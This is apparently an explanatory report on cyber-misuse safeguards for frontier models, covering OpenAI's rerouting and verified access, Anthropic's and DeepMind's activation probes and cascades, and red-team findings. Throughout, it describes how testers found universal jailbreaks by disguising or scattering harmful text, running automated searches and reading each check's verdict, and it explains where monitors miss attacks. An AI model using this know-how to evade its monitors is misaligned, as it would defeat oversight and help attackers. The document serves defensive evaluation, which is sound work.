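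Because the monitor makes so many mistakes, what happens to flagged requests matters a lot. OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, instead of refusing to answer. A programmer flagged by mistake still gets help, while an attacker loses access to the stronger model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. At launch, only a test version of the command-line tool notified users of the switch, though OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days.

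The protection depends on how much weaker the fallback model is, and OpenAI's own figures on this are mixed. Of the 11 simulated attacks with reported results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 and GPT-5.2 Thinking completed 7. In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better on network attacks, succeeding 100% of the time versus 86%, and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, at 80% versus 72%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, rerouting may have removed less capability than the High rating implies.

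OpenAI designed these safeguards around sustained campaigns, which it distinguishes from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. The espionage group of 2025 ran a sustained campaign, while the ransomware seller probably falls under conventional abuse. OpenAI still trains the model to refuse to create malware and prohibits malware creation in its usage rules, but a High rating does not measure how well a model resists ordinary criminals.

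Anthropic's cyber safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models block requests rather than rerouting them. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, they block both prohibited uses and high-risk dual-use work by default, and verified users can have only the dual-use work unblocked. A blocked attacker gets no answer instead of the weaker one that rerouting would provide, but a mistaken block is also worse for an honest user.

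### Watching the account

After studying past attacks, OpenAI concluded that it could assess the risk better by looking at whole campaigns than at single actions. Its monitor therefore also adds to a record of each account. A flagged Codex session leads to further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, review by a person. Reviewers consider how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. OpenAI says it can then warn the user, restrict access to the most capable models, or suspend or ban the account.

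The monitor's low precision also affects review, where OpenAI warns that wrong flags create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem and reviewers take longer to reach the real attackers. OpenAI also describes "mosaic" risk, in which attackers assemble a campaign from many low-risk answers, as under-studied. The account record is meant to detect escalation, but answers that the monitor never flags would add little to it.

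Penalties on accounts can also be harsher than the evidence justifies. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, users with accounts affected by the safeguards could regain access to the model by verifying their identity. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not suit everyone and planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. A wrong flag would then affect one request instead of all the user's requests. But a request-level check has less history to draw on, unless it also uses the account's record.

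Monitoring an account over time requires storing its conversations, which some businesses don't want an AI company to do. Banks and hospitals, for instance, may have contracts or legal duties that limit where their data can go. Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their conversations, but this makes it much harder to find misuse that builds up over many requests.

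Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards helps zero-retention customers find misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. It entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It should work well for a company worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It probably offers less protection if the company itself is the attacker, because the attacker would then control the storage.

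### Verified access

OpenAI launched its verified-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could apply for access for a whole team. Any logged-in user could use the model's cyber abilities at first, but people who often did high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access.

OpenAI argued that capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available from many companies, so defenders should get strong tools early. It also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. It still prohibits verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorisation.

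An identity check mainly makes it easier to hold users responsible and harder for banned users to return. It doesn't reveal what a user will do with an exploit. OpenAI accepts that some attackers may get through, that the company it uses to verify identities may make mistakes, and that banned users may come back under new names. It therefore continues to monitor verified users, and those who often ask for harmful actions can lose access.

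Later in 2026, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for vetted security workers, and split it in two. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes the difference. Daybreak Blue offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cyber safeguards, for work such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests.

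OpenAI measures the effect with an internal test of how often a model completes advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains or ways around a login system. The Next Web reports these results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, its predecessor | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |

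Removing the system-level safeguards from Sol raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, while GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training raised it by about 93 points. Nearly all of the refusals on these requests therefore came from the model's own training. The classifiers are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse, so they have nothing to block when Sol declines a plain request, but they may still matter against jailbreaks.

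The gap measures willingness more than skill. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them. On the ExploitBench benchmark, Sol through Daybreak Blue did best in the standard setting. A model that completes 2% of advanced requests seems unlikely to lead such a benchmark unless the two tests involve very different tasks. The completion rate probably depends heavily on which requests OpenAI included and how it worded them.

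GPT-5.6-Cyber clearly helped defenders. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of the browser's protections, but Google has since fixed both. Anyone who stole a Daybreak Red account would have the same tool, so OpenAI required a physical security key on every individual Daybreak account from September 2026.

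Anthropic made account security part of its own programme when it introduced three tiers in October. The conditions become stricter from the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, to the highest, which covers critical infrastructure.

| Tier | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Verified identity, a description of the work and security controls |
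| Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same, with security requirements for this tier |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government; members of the earlier Project Glasswing transfer without a new review for current models |

Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys with phishing-resistant login by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. Under that rule, the criminals who used a stolen key for three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. Customers must also let Anthropic retain data, except for some that already have zero retention on Fable or Mythos.

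Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the abilities on or put them to another use. A security company needs separate approval before it uses its access on a customer's systems. Its own staff must operate the model and deliver only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. As of October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that let a company's customers use the model themselves. Anthropic would know the company offering such a product but not the person asking for the exploit, which is the problem verification was meant to solve.

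## Checks that read the model's internal activations, 2026

Requests from users who haven't applied for verified access still go through automatic checks, which must use little enough compute to run on every exchange. In January 2026, Anthropic published a second generation of its Constitutional Classifiers that needed far less compute, largely because the first check reads activations the model has already computed. Like the 2025 version, it guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not malicious code. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Reflection AI applied similar checks to cyber requests the same year.

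### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to hide harm that was visible only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much such disguises reduced the quality of the model's answers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive a much worse answer. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces quality less.

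The exchange classifier first scores the request alone, then scores it together with the growing answer after each new batch of tokens. The software saves its work on the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The team found that a classifier trained to check requests also worked well on exchanges, so the exchange classifier needed no special training.

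Paid testers then attacked both designs, looking for jailbreaks that worked on at least six of eight questions about weapons. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the new exchange classifier, about half the rate. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five, so the improvement is plausible but not proven.

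The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computing than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

A cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. Its cost is

total cost = cost of first stage + (share passed up × cost of second stage)

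Suppose the first stage checks all traffic, using 1% as much computation as the model, and sends 5% of that traffic to a second stage, which uses 50% as much computation as the model on the traffic it checks. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5%, compared with 50% for running the second stage on everything. If the first stage sent on 20% of traffic, the total would rise to 11%. That could happen on a coding service, where many innocent requests resemble attacks.

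The first stage doesn't block anything, so the developer can set it to flag a lot of harmless traffic without annoying users. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, because that exchange never reaches the second stage. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

In Anthropic's first cascade, both stages were exchange classifiers that read text. The first used about a third as much computing per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the original exchange classifier, with about the same rate of successful attacks. However, the newer model in the second stage accounted for a threefold saving by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a twofold saving. The first stage made up 77% of the remaining computing, and reducing the total much further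 required something that used less computing than a language model.

### How the probe scores each token

A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

The symbols mean the following:

- t is the token's position in the exchange.
- a(t) is the list of activations at that token, with the lists from all the model's layers joined together.
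- w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and w · a(t) is the sum of every activation times its weight.
- b is a constant that raises or lowers every score equally.
- z(t) is the raw score, which can be any number.
- σ is the function that converts the raw score into p(t), the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives about 95%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

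In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. In an example from the 2026 paper, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

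A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so the team smooths the scores. During training, the probe uses the average of the last M raw scores:

average(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

The best results came with M at about 16 tokens. In use, the software keeps a running average instead:

s(t) = α × z(t) + (1 − α) × s(t − 1)

Here s(t) is the smoothed score, and α is a fraction that sets how much the newest token counts. This version needs only the previous value of s, whereas an ordinary average would need the last M scores. Suppose, for example, that α is 0.1 and the smoothed score has settled at −4. One token with a raw score of 6 raises it only to −3, and it takes five such tokens in a row to push it above 0. Smoothing therefore delays detection by a few tokens, which is a small part of a program thousands of tokens long.

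The training also changes how the probe treats a harmless opening. The 2025 classifiers learned to predict the label of the whole answer, so they could only guess if ransomware and a backup tool shared the same opening. The probe's training still uses one label for the whole exchange, but it weights the error at each token by

weight(t) = e^(average(t) / T) / (sum of the same quantity over all tokens)

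where T is a constant that the team set to 1. A token with an average score of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the shared opening a low score at almost no penalty, as long as its score rises once the harm appears. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer gets a heavy penalty, which suits a check that can end an answer with one false alarm. This should help with code, although the researchers tested it only on questions about weapons.

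The team tested the probe on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks from earlier human testing. It missed about 1.4% of them, fewer than the small text classifier from the first cascade and almost as few as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the same test set, which may slightly overstate how well the combinations work, but equal weights did almost as well.

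### Results of the finished system

Anthropic's final design uses the probe as the first stage and a text classifier as the second. For an exchange that the probe passes up, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage therefore can't simply overrule the first. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%.

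| System | Successful attacks / attempts | Computing (exchange classifier = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 67 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 100 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 / 569,000 | 19 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 2.3 | 0.050% |

The final system used over 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking. During the trial, the system recorded which exchanges it would have refused but did not block them.

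Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original classifiers' 0.38%, a fall of 87%. That comparison favors the new system, because the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% of traffic when the team rebuilt it for this study. Measured against the rebuilt version, the fall is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so wrong refusals can't exceed that share of this traffic, but the wrong-refusal rate could easily be higher among people who frequently ask about sensitive subjects.

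Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and none that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks at the rate seen in testing of separate classifiers. This is good evidence that the cheaper system is no weaker than the old one, and some evidence that it is stronger.

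That result isn't evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. In the same bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got a model guarded by the cascade of text classifiers to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Probes trained on cyber requests

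In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes checked only users' messages, not the model's answers. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text classifier.

| Mistake | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
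|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Single attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests that an AI had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

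The probe was about ten times more likely to flag a harmless security request than an ordinary coding request. Kramár and colleagues chose settings that favoured programmers by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

These results complicate Anthropic's claim that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its final output. The probe did better than Gemini against known jailbreaks but missed twice as many requests disguised by an AI. Reading activations may protect against familiar tricks but not against requests whose apparent meaning has changed. Some of the probe's misses may be labelling errors, because heavy disguise can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, although the team used an automated check to guard against this.

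Long prompts caused a different problem, which matters for coding agents that read whole codebases. A probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99.1% of attack requests in prompts that were mostly hundreds of thousands of tokens long, because a harmful request of 100 tokens hardly changes an average over 900,000. A probe that used the highest scores instead caught every attack but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe uses the highest weighted average over any ten-token window. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

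The team also built a cascade that differs from Anthropic's. It allows a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it immediately if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped.

By November, probes could also follow an agent's work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe carries a running memory from token to token, so its score can reflect what the user said much earlier. The team used a language model to label each request, action or explanation separately, rather than labelling whole conversations, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful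 request and stop flagging when the model refused.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. Most of this advantage came from locating the harm within sessions. The two were almost equally good at identifying which sessions contained any harm, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The probe had been trained on over a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given instructions. The team left out passages that its labelling model couldn't classify with confidence, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

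Three other results from the same study matter for a check that has to stop code partway:

- **Timing.** In 28% of harmful sessions, the first alert came only after the first harmful passage, and in another 6% there was no alert.
- **Real use.** At a stricter setting of 1% false alarms, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful sessions that the team had generated, but only 72.7% of those from actual deployment.
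- **False alarms on programming.** The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the 5% setting, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%.

The probe needs little arithmetic, but it still slowed Beam, which ran on four processors. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced output by only 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8% with 64 users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

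### How GPT-5.6 pauses and checks an answer

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers for cyber and biological risks with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Only the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have them. In higher-risk uses, the classifiers can pause output to the user while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra.

A false alarm from the classifier that reads activations only delays the answer briefly, so OpenAI can make the classifier more sensitive than it could if each alarm ended the answer. OpenAI also sends worrying conversations from this system to its safety reasoner, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

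OpenAI's two-tier monitor also covers every conversation on Sol, Terra and Luna, the smallest of the three models. In the first tier, all three have a fast topical classifier that picks out messages about cybersecurity or biology, an updated version of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. Sol and Terra also have topical classifiers that read activations. If any classifier flags a message, the monitor sends it to the second tier, the safety reasoner, which blocks high-risk answers.

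For users without verified access, the reasoner also blocks some dual-use help that the model's own training would allow, such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale and chaining exploits. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It doesn't say how much of the blocked activity was harmful, but it expected enough mistakes to add an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

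OpenAI measured the two-tier monitor from end to end on a deliberately difficult set of examples, which specialists and employees had checked.

| Share of risky cases caught | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| From the model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

Overall, the system missed about 5% of the risky biology cases and 19% of the cyber cases. These cases are unusually hard, so it probably misses a smaller share in ordinary use. OpenAI published no false-positive rate with these figures, so we can't tell how many harmless requests the system also blocked.

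### Why recall is lower for cyber than for biology

OpenAI doesn't explain the gap of 14 percentage points, so any explanation is an inference. One reason may be that reading the prompt as well as the answer added almost nothing in cybersecurity, while in biology it seems to have removed about half of the remaining misses, from 10.3% to 5.2%. If it had helped as much in cybersecurity, overall recall there would have been about 90%, and the gap would have been 5 points instead of 14.

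One possible reason is that the information missing from a cyber prompt is also missing from the answer. A vague biology question can produce an answer that is clearly about growing a dangerous virus, so the answer adds information the question lacked. But a request to test a server for weaknesses produces code that does that, and neither the request nor the code shows who owns the server.

OpenAI's biology policy restricts particular kinds of laboratory help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, and a single message may be enough to recognise them. Its cybersecurity policy allows people to look for vulnerabilities in code but prohibits long automated searches and chained exploits against other people's live systems. Whether a session violates the cybersecurity policy can depend on how long it runs and what it targets, so the monitor may not be able to detect a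 violation from any single message.

The topical classifiers in the first tier could also contribute to the misses. Few conversations mention toxins or viruses, but programming is one of the main uses of these models, and the classifiers may miss a risky step in the middle of a long session about something else. OpenAI hasn't published the first tier's recall for the newer models. If it caught 90% of cyber content, the minimum that OpenAI set for GPT-5.3-Codex, it would account for about half of the 19% that GPT-5.6's system missed.

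Alternatively, OpenAI may accept lower recall to avoid blocking defenders. It argues that broad access to dual-use cyber skills currently does more good than harm, because its models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. When Alfano and colleagues lowered their probe's target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the share of harmful passages it caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. A threshold difference of that size could produce OpenAI's entire gap, even if both kinds of harm were equally easy to recognise.

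The two test sets may also differ in difficulty. OpenAI built both from the same kinds of sources, but that doesn't ensure that borderline cyber cases are as hard as borderline biology cases. Google's results suggest that at least part of the gap is real, because checks made mistakes more often on harmless security work than on ordinary code. But those results include no matching test for biology.

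How much a 19% miss rate helps an attacker depends on whether the misses are independent. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new jailbreak for each one would make an attack take much more work. If each risky exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, the chance of ten getting through in a row would be less than one in ten million. But the monitor probably misses some kinds of request consistently, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. A universal jailbreak also works from one turn to the next, so the number of turns offers little protection against it.

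## What outside testers found

Most of the recall and refusal rates so far come from the companies that built the safeguards and chose the test cases. Outside testers look for any way through the whole system, so they mainly report how long it took to find a jailbreak and how much it unlocked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, have done much of this work on leading models. Developers also hire private red-teaming companies before a launch.

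### Government testers and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary work with both institutes. The institutes attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models' release, and continued afterward. The results concern weapons of mass destruction, not malicious code.

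The testers had far more access than a customer does. Anthropic gave them unreleased prototypes and a range of models, from unprotected to fully guarded, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it on harder ones. They also had the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, the specific requests the classifiers had to block, and the classifiers' scores in real time.

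Outside testers found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Some attacks disguised harmful text, and others planted false information that misled the classifiers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and left the underlying weakness open to other attacks. The exchange classifier, which Anthropic published four months later, addresses one method the testers had used, scattering harmful text through harmless material.

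The government testers also built software that automatically improves attacks. It turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. In early 2026, automated search defeated Anthropic's first-generation classifiers.

Anthropic's account shows that skilled people with this much access found universal jailbreaks. It doesn't show how hard they had to work, because Anthropic published no success rates or hours worked.

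### Ten minutes for one system, seven hours for another

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information with about the same accuracy as similar models without safeguards.

The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, and it then complied with 98% of the harmful requests. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new, complex attack, after which it complied with 89%. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.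 It expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

Two systems don't make a trend, however, and other comparisons in the report reveal how uneven the progress was.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers' models, biology requests | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes outside biology | 5 hours for biology |
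| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The most relevant comparison for malicious code is between different kinds of request on the same model. The institute doesn't identify the request outside biology, so it may not have involved hacking, but both of the institute's explanations for the gap apply to code. Developers may build extra monitors for only one kind of harm, and harm is harder to block in a subject with many legitimate uses, such as programming. Safeguards were uneven even within a single kind of misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

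More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Developers who use small classifiers to save computing power take on some of that risk.

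The institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available, giving defenders an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. It estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, so the buffer for any one ability may be short. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, the UK institute published results for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Digital Today reports that the work took about six hours. OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but the institute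 did not verify the final fix, so its result describes the earlier safeguards.

For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI and the institute worked in rounds. The testers reported their jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and the testers attacked it again. In every round up to the launch, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. OpenAI reports that some of these let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

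The institute had separately tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. Real company networks are larger and more complex than the simulation. Even so, a jailbreak that leaves the model's skill intact gives an attacker a more capable tool than it would have a few months earlier.

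Four private companies also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They used human experts and automated tools, and focused on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before the launch on 9 July.

### How much the testers' access helped

The GPT-5.6 testers had information that real attackers cannot see. Both the UK institute and the private companies saw the classifiers' labels during testing and could read the reasoning of the model that monitors risky conversations. The institute also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy.

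Seeing each check's verdict can make a search much faster. In a simplified example, a request must pass three checks, and only one of 20 variations gets past each check. A tester who sees each verdict can work on the checks one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. Someone who learns only whether the request passed all three may need 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). Invited testers also don't risk losing their accounts with each failed try, as ordinary attackers do.

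An outsider with the same skill would therefore probably need far more hours than the institute did. But the access helps only with finding a jailbreak. Once somebody has found one, anyone who obtains it can use it without seeing any labels. Attackers also outnumber government testers and have no deadline.

The result was very different in Anthropic's bounty programme, where paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its probe-based classifiers and found one high-risk jailbreak. Anthropic's system may be stronger, but the tests also differed in subject matter and in the testers' skill and access, and nobody has had the same testers attack both systems on the same task.

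### What OpenAI's 0% covers

OpenAI ran its own search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI measured how much damage a jailbreak could do by applying it to CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The table gives the results for the best jailbreak OpenAI found.

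| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, for comparison | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

This is a demanding way to score a jailbreak, because the attacker has to get the model through hundreds of tool interactions and finish with a working result.

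The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its skill when jailbroken. An attacker using the jailbreak would have avoided the loss of quality that disguised requests caused in Anthropic's experiments.

The initial safeguards stopped most of the tasks, but the model still solved 10.0% of them, about an eighth of what it could solve without safeguards. At that rate, an attacker who needs to break into one particular system would usually fail, but one who would accept any victim could try ten targets and expect to succeed against about one.

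The 0% result applies only to this jailbreak. OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to strengthen the safeguards, then ran the same jailbreak again. A fix that recognised only that technique would also have scored 0%. Testing whether a fix works more widely requires attacks that its designers haven't seen. The UK institute tried such attacks in each round and found another universal jailbreak every time.

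### Whether long attacks protect the defender

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks and is less concerned about those that unlock a single task, because it expects a serious attack to take too many turns for an attacker to jailbreak each one separately.

If every turn has the same independent chance of a block, and one block ends the attack, then

chance of finishing = (1 − b)ⁿ

where b is the chance of a block at each turn and n is the number of turns. With a 5% chance per turn, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of 100-turn attempts would pass. A check that misses 19 turns in 20 would still stop nearly every long attack.

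The assumption of independence does not hold if some attackers have a universal jailbreak. Suppose that half of all attackers have a jailbreak the checks never catch, while the other half face a 10% chance of a block at each turn. The average chance at the start is still 5%, but about 50% of attempts succeed instead of 0.6%, nearly all of them by attackers with the jailbreak. A developer that knew only the average block rate could not tell the two situations apart.

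The calculation also assumes that a block ends the attack. If the attacker can reword the request and carry on, completing 100 turns takes about 105 tries, so the check barely slows the attacker. If the developer instead closes the account at the third block, about 11% of attackers would finish before losing it. The many-turns argument depends heavily on what the developer does after a block, and on how easily the attacker can open another account or buy access through a reseller.

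The test results support OpenAI's argument only for narrow jailbreaks. The argument doesn't cover universal jailbreaks that last through long tasks, and the UK testers found some. OpenAI's CyberGym result also fits poorly with the assumption that blocks are independent. About 12% of the tasks that the model could otherwise solve got past the initial safeguards. If each task had involved 200 interactions with an equal and independent chance of a block, the chance of a block at each interaction would have been only about 1%.

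That seems low for a system whose monitor caught 80.6% of risky cases on OpenAI's difficult test set, although many steps in a task look harmless and the jailbreak was meant to avoid detection. More likely, something set off the checks in most tasks but not in the rest.

Attacks may also be getting shorter. The security company Irregular estimated that each success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If a more efficient model also needs fewer turns, there are fewer chances to block an attack. With a 5% chance of a block on each turn, 21% of 30-turn attacks would get through.

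By September, OpenAI was considering a wider range of attacks. Its analysis for Astra covers attacks split across sessions and accounts, repeated attempts and stolen trusted accounts. OpenAI still prioritizes reusable jailbreaks, but it also tracks those that work on only one task if that task is an important step towards severe harm.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra

A failure of the safeguards could do more harm with GPT-6 Astra than with earlier models. It is the first model to receive OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

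OpenAI first repeated the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, then tried systematic variations on them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This is better evidence than the 0% on CyberGym, because the variations test whether the fixes work beyond the original attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added protections against them and continued testing.

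One part of this automated work used an estimated 200,000 hours of A100 computing. This estimate leaves out the attacking models and much of the other testing, so it can't be compared directly with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says its newer attacking models find more with the same computing.

Four private companies then tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is the most favourable outside result so far for safeguards against cyber misuse, but it may not apply to all malicious code. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the work. OpenAI used ExploitBench to judge this for cyber requests, so a jailbreak that unlocked ransomware or a credential stealer, but not browser exploits, might not have qualified.

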